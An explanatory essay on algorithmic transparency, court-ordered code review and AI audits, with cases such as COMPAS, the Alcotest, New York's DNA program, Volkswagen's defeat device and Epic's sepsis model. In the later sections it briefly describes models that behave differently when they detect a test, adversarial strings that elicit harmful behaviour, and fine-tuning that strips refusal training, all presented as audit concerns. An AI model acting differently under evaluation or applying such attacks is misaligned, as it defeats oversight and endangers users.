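Ghassemi thinks developers and others can still use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks. Fok and Weld say their argument does not cover debugging or audits. An auditor can spend a week on a suspicious pattern and test it on thousands of cases, while a doctor has a few minutes to decide about one patient. The experiments on individual decisions are therefore poor evidence against giving explanations to auditors.

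### Contesting a decision

These experiments mostly measure whether the person making a decision gets it right, and do not measure whether the person affected can challenge it. Walmsley argues in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that being able to challenge a system's decisions can serve justice and fairness even when nobody fully understands how the system works.

The two aims can require different information. When a debt has been mistyped, a loan officer who reads that "high debt" caused the refusal has no reason to object, and might trust the score more. The applicant can spot the mistake immediately if the lender reveals the number it used. This explanation is useful by Fok and Weld's standard, because the applicant can check it with almost no effort. A right to reasons for a credit decision could therefore be worth having even if the reasons didn't help loan officers.

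Explanations might also discourage justified complaints. If a plausible reason makes users more likely to accept wrong advice, it could also make loan applicants more likely to accept a wrong refusal. Researchers could test this by planting errors in mock loan decisions, giving people different explanations, and counting how many errors they find and how many they persuade the lender to correct.

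Finding an error is also only the first step in challenging a decision. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience". An applicant can correct a mistyped debt without help, but to show that a formula treats a whole district unfairly, they would need other people's records and someone able to analyse them.

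## What has opening the code revealed?

Courts have occasionally ordered the makers of disputed systems to hand over their source code, and these inspections show what technical disclosure can achieve. More often, judges have refused to order it. One well-known refusal concerned COMPAS, the secret score for predicting reoffending that a short list of rules matched in accuracy.

### A score nobody in court could explain

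Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, all rating him a high risk. The trial judge cited them when ruling out probation. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method of weighing each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

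In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. The justices reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the trial judge saw, including the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. One answer listed 12 previous arrests. He could have corrected any wrong answer, or argued that other evidence contradicted the scores. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

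Seeing the answers would let a defendant catch an error like the invented lender's mistyped debt, but not challenge how heavily each arrest counts toward the score. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was right. An expert with the code could probably have settled the question quickly.

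The court did restrict the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge that:

- the method is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
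- nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

These warnings are sensible, but a judge cannot tell from them how far to discount a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

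### A breath test that ran out of memory

In New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the reliability of the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from a driver's breath. A retired judge heard four months of testimony and concluded that the machine was reliable, subject to some changes. The state's highest court then sent the case back so that the defendants could have the source code examined, which revealed an error in the program.

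The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) explains the error. The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways, so two breaths produce four readings. If these differ too much, the driver gives a third breath, for a total of six. The machine should then report the lowest reading from the breaths that agree closely enough. But the programmer had set aside space for only four readings, and when there were six, the program corrupted one from the second breath. If the corrupted reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

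Suppose that a driver's three breaths produce these readings:

| Breath | Infrared reading | Chemical reading |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.084 | 0.082 |

The first breath reading is too far from the others to count. The correct result is 0.079, which the machine truncates to 0.07. Because of the error, the machine skips 0.079, uses 0.082 and reports 0.08, the legal limit.

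The manufacturer's own expert identified the error, and the programmer admitted responsibility and supplied a formula for correcting past results. The correction was possible because the printouts listed all six readings accurately. The court suggested that perhaps 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. The state had doubled the permitted difference between readings, which made third breaths rarer and so hid the problem.

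The defendants' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the court dismissed most of these as matters of style or theory. It found that only one of the four main complaints about the code, the memory error, could produce a wrong result. It ruled the Alcotest reliable, subject to conditions. The inspection helped both sides, since some drivers could have their results corrected and prosecutors could better answer doubts about the rest.

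Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reported that defence lawyers claimed five years later that the state had not revised the software as ordered, but the New Jersey Supreme Court again upheld the test. Even with correct code, readings could be wrong if officials calibrated the machines improperly. In 2024 the court was still dealing with convictions affected by the conduct of one official who had calibrated them.

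### The DNA program that dropped data

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if the suspect did not.

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favour. The software calculates a ratio at each of several places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together.

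New York City's crime laboratory began using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2011. It used FST in about 1,350 cases and refused to let defendants see the code. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes how this changed in the case of Kevin Johnson, whom prosecutors charged with possessing guns that police had found in two socks. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to show Johnson's experts the code. In 2017, at ProPublica's request, she lifted the order keeping the code secret, and ProPublica published it.

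The experts found a step that the laboratory had not disclosed. FST removed a locus from the calculation if the frequencies of the DNA variants detected there added up to at least 97% in any of four population groups. Removing a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1.

The effect on a suspect depends on which loci FST removes. In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) report that FST removed loci with ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33 from one test sample. Removing only the first would have nearly doubled the overall ratio, to the suspect's disadvantage. But the three ratios multiply to about 2.2, so removing all three loci more than halved the overall ratio.

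In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST with and without this step on the laboratory's own 439 test mixtures and found that it affected 104 of them. They compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, and concluded that the step skewed results towards falsely including innocent people.

The figures from Matthews and colleagues show that the step made some of FST's errors look more convincing, but not that FST was generally biased against defendants. In 28,000 comparisons, FST wrongly pointed towards 23 people with the step and 23 without it. With the step, nine of the 23 wrong results counted as at least "moderate" support for the prosecution, compared with five without it. That difference could matter a great deal to the people concerned. The researchers found no evidence that the laboratory had intended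 to disadvantage defendants.

The inspection revealed more about the laboratory's conduct. Soon after FST went into use, staff found a problem with its calculations, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. They ran what they called a performance check, but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. The laboratory later said it did not have to report the change because the method was the same. Defendants could not have disputed this claim without knowing that the program had changed.

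### TrueAllele and the case for testing first

FST's code was then used to argue for opening the code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program whose results New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use against Corey Pickett. In February 2021 an appeal court ruled that an independent expert could examine TrueAllele's source code before a hearing on whether its results were admissible, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The clinic had filed a brief supporting access.

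In 2015 a California court had refused a similar request in the Chubbs case, partly because patents and articles already described TrueAllele's method. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) explain in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* why the New Jersey judges disagreed. TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof of its reliability, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The FST case had also shown that a program in use might not match its published method. Outsiders knew this only because Judge Caproni had opened FST's code.

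The Pickett ruling is an exception, since courts declined to order the release of TrueAllele's code in 21 of the 24 proceedings Cen and colleagues counted in which defendants sought it. Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider, according to *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021), a notice from TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics. The case was still in litigation when Buckleton and colleagues wrote about it. The 2021 ruling therefore bears on who should be allowed to look at the code, not on whether it contains errors.

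Buckleton and colleagues doubt that code review finds many errors. They help develop STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, so they have a commercial interest, but they also know how developers find errors in such programs. They list 18 errors in DNA programs already in use, 14 of them in STRmix, and report that people found every one by testing the program, using it or repeating its calculations. Programmers then read a small part of the code to find the cause.

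Anyone can read the code of EuroForMix, a DNA analysis program. For a person whose DNA was in a mixture, EuroForMix gave a ratio of about 0.02, which was evidence against the person's DNA being there, while another program, STRmix, gave about 6 × 10¹⁹. This discrepancy led EuroForMix's developer to the error. Buckleton and colleagues struggled to see it even after he had directed them to the right section of code. They also cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatally. A physicist and an operator exposed one of its faults by working out how to reproduce it.

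This is good evidence that reading code without running it is inefficient. It is weaker evidence that inspection adds little, because independent reviews can find few errors if courts and companies rarely allow them. The examples also leave out the Alcotest, where a court-ordered code review found a serious error. In the FST case, Johnson's experts noticed that their copy of the program gave a different result from the laboratory's published one and traced the difference to the undisclosed step. They found the step by testing, but they could test FST only because a judge had ordered its disclosure.

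A copy that experts can run is therefore at least as important as permission to read the code. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that TrueAllele reviewers could at first take notes only with pen and paper, but later won access to a copy they could run. Buckleton and colleagues support a defendant's right to have the code reviewed under supervision, and say that STRmix gives defence experts a working copy for a renewable 60-day period. According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), STRmix's makers said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

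### Two car makers

Some Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated without any command. NASA engineers studied the electronics for the US road safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that would explain this, but cautioned that they had not proved one impossible. In 2013 Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined the code for the side suing Toyota, testified in an Oklahoma jury trial over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. He said that the failure of one software task could leave the throttle open, and that the car's safeguards might not catch it. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory had a certain kind of protection against errors.

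The jury found against Toyota, although Barr had shown only how such a car could accelerate by itself, not that this one did. The two reviews show that the assurance "experts have inspected the code" can mislead, because it does not specify which parts they saw, for how long, or what they assumed about the hardware.

In the Volkswagen case, testing came before code inspection. Buckleton and colleagues recount how Arvind Thiruvengadam, a researcher at West Virginia University, tested two of the company's diesel cars and found that Volkswagen's claims of low emissions were unjustified. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much of the regulated nitrogen oxides.

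Kirill Levchenko, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, later led a team that found how the software did this. They got copies of the code from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. A section labelled the "acoustic condition" detected the circumstances of an emissions test and switched on the controls. Road tests were enough to show that the cars polluted too much, but the code helped to show that this was deliberate, which matters when a court has to distinguish fraud from a mistake.

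### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers after Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from their branches. For years, the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice* quotes Baroness Hamwee, who chaired a Lords committee on technology in the justice system, citing the managers' cases as a warning against assuming that "the computer" is always right.

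Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office. Their case depended heavily on Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, and on experts who could interpret them. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that the earliest version was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

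The error records were more useful than the code alone would have been, because they described problems that had already happened and showed that Fujitsu knew about them. An expert who found a bug by reading the code would still have had to show that it had affected real branches.

English law had made such evidence hard to obtain. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament removed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a record, but a branch manager who did doubt one needed evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

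Cen and colleagues describe the same "Catch-22" in recent American and Canadian cases about automated systems. A person needs information to justify a request for access, but cannot get it without access. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the English presumption that a computer system works. One remedy would be to require anyone relying on a disputed system to disclose its error records before the presumption applies. This would cost much less than a code review, and it would have helped the branch managers.

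| System | Who had access | What testing or use showed | What inspection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Its maker | Studies disagreed about its accuracy | Nothing, because the defence could not inspect it |
| Alcotest | Experts for the defendants and the manufacturer | A first inquiry judged it reliable | A memory error that affected some tests with three breaths |
| FST | Defence experts, then the public | One result differed from the published one | An undisclosed step that dropped data |
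| TrueAllele | An independent expert, under the 2021 ruling | Studies supported it, mostly by its developer | The ruling granted access but did not assess the code |
| Toyota | NASA, then experts in a lawsuit | Drivers reported sudden acceleration | NASA found no electronic cause; Barr found a possible one |
| Volkswagen | Researchers who found the code online | Cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory | The instructions that recognised a test |
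| Horizon | Experts with access to error records | Branch accounts showed unexplained shortfalls | Proof that bugs had caused false shortfalls |

### From hand-written software to learned models

Programmers wrote the rules that caused these failures, so an inspector could find those rules in the code. An inspector can find some faults in AI systems the same way, because every learned model relies on ordinary software to prepare the data, fill in missing values and turn a score into a decision. A step like FST's could easily be part of this software, and a general description of the system might not mention it. Cen and colleagues give data processing choices and threshold values as examples of details that such descriptions omit.

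Code review would not have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia project, because no programmer had written it. A neural network could also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and its code would contain no section labelled "acoustic condition" for an inspector to find. Anthropic's researchers had to examine Claude's activations to discover that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test.

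Errors in learned models are also harder to correct. The Alcotest's programmer could identify his mistake and supply a formula for recalculating old results. If a neural network has produced wrong results for some defendants, retraining it does not establish the correct result for each of them.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot see a model's weights might learn as much by running many queries, if they have enough computing power and the records of past use. This is plausible for questions that an investigator can answer by comparing results, such as whether a hiring model rejects older applicants more often. It is less plausible for rare failures, because the investigator may never try the input that triggers one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that developers can disclose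 a good deal about even the most opaque models, including characteristics of their training data and their error rates for different groups.

Examining a system's code this way requires the right version. Matthews and colleagues did not have the version of FST that preceded the laboratory's rewrite, so they imitated it by switching off the step that dropped data. That was reasonable because they knew which function to switch off. A retrained neural network may differ from its predecessor in billions of weights, so nobody can recreate the old model by reversing one change. Cen and colleagues warn that a developer may have updated or withdrawn a model by the time a case reaches court.

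## Can audits and testing replace disclosure?

The University of Edinburgh researchers proposed to the House of Lords committee that regulators license critical systems using standardised tests. This could get around the problem of unreadable models. A maker could keep its code secret, and nobody would have to give up accuracy to get a model that people can follow.

Governments already license human drivers by testing how they drive, without examining how their brains recognise a cyclist. The test can take less than an hour because the examiner knows a great deal about people in general, and can assume that someone who stops for a cyclist in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Nobody can safely assume this of a neural network, so its tests have to cover much more.

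### How an audit works

An audit starts with a checkable criterion. Suppose a regulator tells the invented lender that every district's approval rate must be at least 80% of the highest district's. The auditor needs access to past decisions and applicants' addresses, and must then choose a sample. If the lender approved 60 of 100 sampled applicants from one district and 42 of 100 from another, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70, which fails. But the gap of 18 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With 1,000 applicants from each district and the same approval rates, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

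The auditor can then test possible causes, for example by comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts. The audit report should explain what the auditor examined and whether the lender met the criterion. If the lender did not, it needs to fix the formula or stop using it, and the auditor needs to check again.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a cheaper procedure modelled on financial auditing. The company tests its own system and submits the evidence. The auditor reviews it, interviews staff, and may watch them rerun a calculation. The auditor then publishes a verdict on each criterion and certifies whether the system passed. Lam and colleagues, who work for or with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, argue that auditors who run their own tests may be too involved to judge those tests impartially.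 But they concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only checks a company's tests is also unlikely to find a fault that the company never tested for.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They put source code in the last kind, along with documentation, because the code describes how developers built the system.

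| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run standard tests and search for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Search for failures with better guidance |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study the model's workings and look for hidden abilities |
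| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their source and choose tests the developer did not run |

An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. With language models, such methods can find strings that look like nonsense but cause harmful behaviour, and that a person typing ordinary questions would almost never discover. An auditor without the weights can sometimes use these strings too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box attacks on an open model. Such transfers reduce the advantage of white-box access, at least where a similar open model exists.

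Auditors can also test a model by retraining it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. An auditor who tries this can find out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

The developer's documents and conversations with its staff help an auditor decide what to test. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, the auditor has a reason to test the model on questions from other countries.

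Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it does not. But if nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. However, an auditor who fails to find this information with one method hasn't proved that it is missing, because the methods for reading a model's activity are still imperfect.

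*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues persuasively that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this provides evidence about the system itself. An auditor who has only documents can assess only a description of the system, and New York's DNA program did not match its published description. But the paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test.

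Companies have their own reasons for preferring black-box audits. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Testing has found more errors than reading code has, but the Alcotest's memory error shows that testing is not always better.

Developers also worry that auditors could leak their models. This is a good reason to control how auditors get access, but a weak reason to refuse it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure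 remains difficult, because some test results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were in roughly the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

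The score did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care that Black patients received. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients, and an auditor who checked only its accuracy on costs would have passed it.

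Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, its scores and separate health records, and they knew that its target was cost. They did not rely on its weights or source code. With the scores and health records alone, they could have shown the disparity but would have had to guess the cause. To test their explanation, they trained new models on the hospital's data. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions.

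Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost. In the maker's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues caution that other developers may be less cooperative. In this case, one sentence of documentation stating that the score predicts cost was more useful than the full source code would have been.

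### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and hospitals try to treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that warns staff which patients are at risk. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83; random guessing would score 0.5. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 27,697 of their hospital's patients. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

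Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The difference matters because a model can score well on Epic's definition by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection. An expert reading the formula might have noticed this, but could not have used it to calculate how often the alerts would be wrong in Michigan.

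The original model was a form of logistic regression. Its replacement, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, which are much harder to read. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This supports the Edinburgh researchers, since a regulator who insisted on the more readable model would have kept the worse one. However, the improvement may not come only from the boosted trees, because Epic had also responded to criticisms of its method and let each hospital tune the new version to its own records.

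Even the new version raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital's cut-off may not work at another. Results also depend on how testers measure performance. In Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when each visit counted once, but 0.75 when the model had to predict every 15 minutes whether sepsis would begin within four hours.

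One hospital's test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another's patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the original model had produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The Michigan result also did not oblige anyone else to act on it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version four years later, in August 2025.

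### What a clean test record can show

The sepsis model made mistakes so often that researchers could simply count them. Safety-critical systems should fail very rarely, which makes testing much less informative. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

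(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is approximately

p = 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but cannot rule out a rate of one in 200.

| Target failure rate | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 trials |
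| 1 in 1 million trials | 3 million trials |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

The third row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The paper calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. A large commercial fleet can cover such distances faster, but the public bears the risk while it does.

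The last row shows the target aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 340 years to reach 3 billion hours, so aviation engineers have to rely on evidence about the design.

Suppose an aircraft has three control channels and can fly safely with any one of them. If each channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). Engineers can check each channel's failure rate with 3,000 failure-free hours of testing, but those tests would not show that the failures are independent. If all three channels run the same faulty code, one unusual input could disable them together. A regulator has to examine the design to find out what the channels share. For learned models, the regulator also has to examine the training data,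 because three networks trained on the same pictures might all miss the same unusual obstacle. A safety case would have to include this evidence about what the channels share.

The rule of three is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker searches for the rare inputs that cause failures, so a low failure rate on random inputs offers little protection against attacks.

Conditions can change even without an attacker. The University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, and adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Either way, tests on pre-pandemic patients could not have shown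 whether the alerts would still be useful. The hospital learned of the problem from its nurses and could respond quickly because it was able to switch the alerts off.

Updates cause a similar difficulty because, strictly speaking, a changed model starts again with no failure-free trials, however many miles the previous version drove. If a car maker said that an update affected only the dashboard display, a regulator would need information about the design to check that. Monitoring a system in use can reveal faults that earlier tests missed, but usually only after some of them have done harm. This is acceptable for a hospital's sepsis alarm, which doctors can overrule, but not for an airline's autopilot.

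### Who pays the auditor?

Companies normally pay the auditors who examine their finances. Lam and colleagues would allow the same arrangement for AI audits if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling the same client other services, making them legally liable for false assurances, and having the government choose them. Lam and colleagues also report that most audits stay unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. An unpublished audit may help the company, but it gives a patient or job applicant no reason to trust the system. Outsiders also can't judge whether the auditor did a good job.

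AI audits also had no agreed procedure when Lam and colleagues wrote in 2024, so two auditors could examine the same system and reach different verdicts. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which regulate online platforms. They warn that traditional auditing firms could fill this gap by reducing ambitious research methods to standard checks carried out by subcontractors on tight deadlines. Their forecast is based on the laws and the firms' own submissions and advertising, not on completed audits.

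The Digital Services Act also lets approved independent researchers, as an alternative to paid auditors, request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Academics with access to hospital records, not auditors hired by the makers, discovered the problems with the health score and the sepsis model. That is some evidence for giving outside researchers similar rights in other fields.

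### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

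These ratios are the only analysis the law explicitly requires. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out such audits, added criteria on how the employer assesses and manages risk. In their example, a tool displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first. An auditor who looked only at the scores could miss the effect of page placement.

Few employers have published anything under New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool or is ignoring the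 law.

The city's enforcement did not resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Requiring employers to declare which tools they use would have made the audit rule much easier to enforce, so auditing here depended on a basic form of disclosure that the law did not require.

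## Who should see what?

New York's hiring law did not let outsiders find out which employers used automated tools. Companies and public bodies usually defend such secrecy by arguing that disclosure would let people game the system, competitors copy it or attackers exploit it. These arguments sometimes justify keeping particular information from a particular audience, but they are often used to withhold much more.

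### Gaming

If a lender publishes its formula, dishonest applicants learn how to score well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, then offered them money if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Telling people how the app made its guesses reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

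The Kenyan experiment also showed how to limit the damage. The researchers measured how hard it was for people to change each behaviour and found, for instance, that sending more texts was easier than receiving more. They then built models that accounted for these differences, and transparency reduced the performance of these models by only about 8%. That is still a real loss, but phone use is unusually easy to change.

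Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions all hold:

- the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know;
- people can change the information it uses;
- changing it costs them less than they gain;
- the change does not make them any more deserving of a good decision.

In the invented lender example, the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 14 could legitimately reach the cut-off by paying off £4,000, because they really would owe less. Moving £4,000 of the debt into a relative's name would be gaming, but the lender could make that harder by checking who is responsible for the debt, without hiding the formula.

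Accurate rules are often hard to game. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, a charity wants staff who are devoted to community service. It can safely announce that it wants people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, because few others would do that just to get the job. Asking for ten hours in total would be easy to game, but it would also be a poor test of devotion. Some accurate rules are still easy to game. If police identify gang members by watching a hideout, the gang can evade detection by moving.

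### Can openness improve prediction?

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the price of transparency as the designer's cost when the algorithm is public divided by the designer's cost when it is secret. A price of 1.1 means openness raises the cost by 10%. Cofone and Strandburg cite research suggesting that openness can sometimes help the designer instead.

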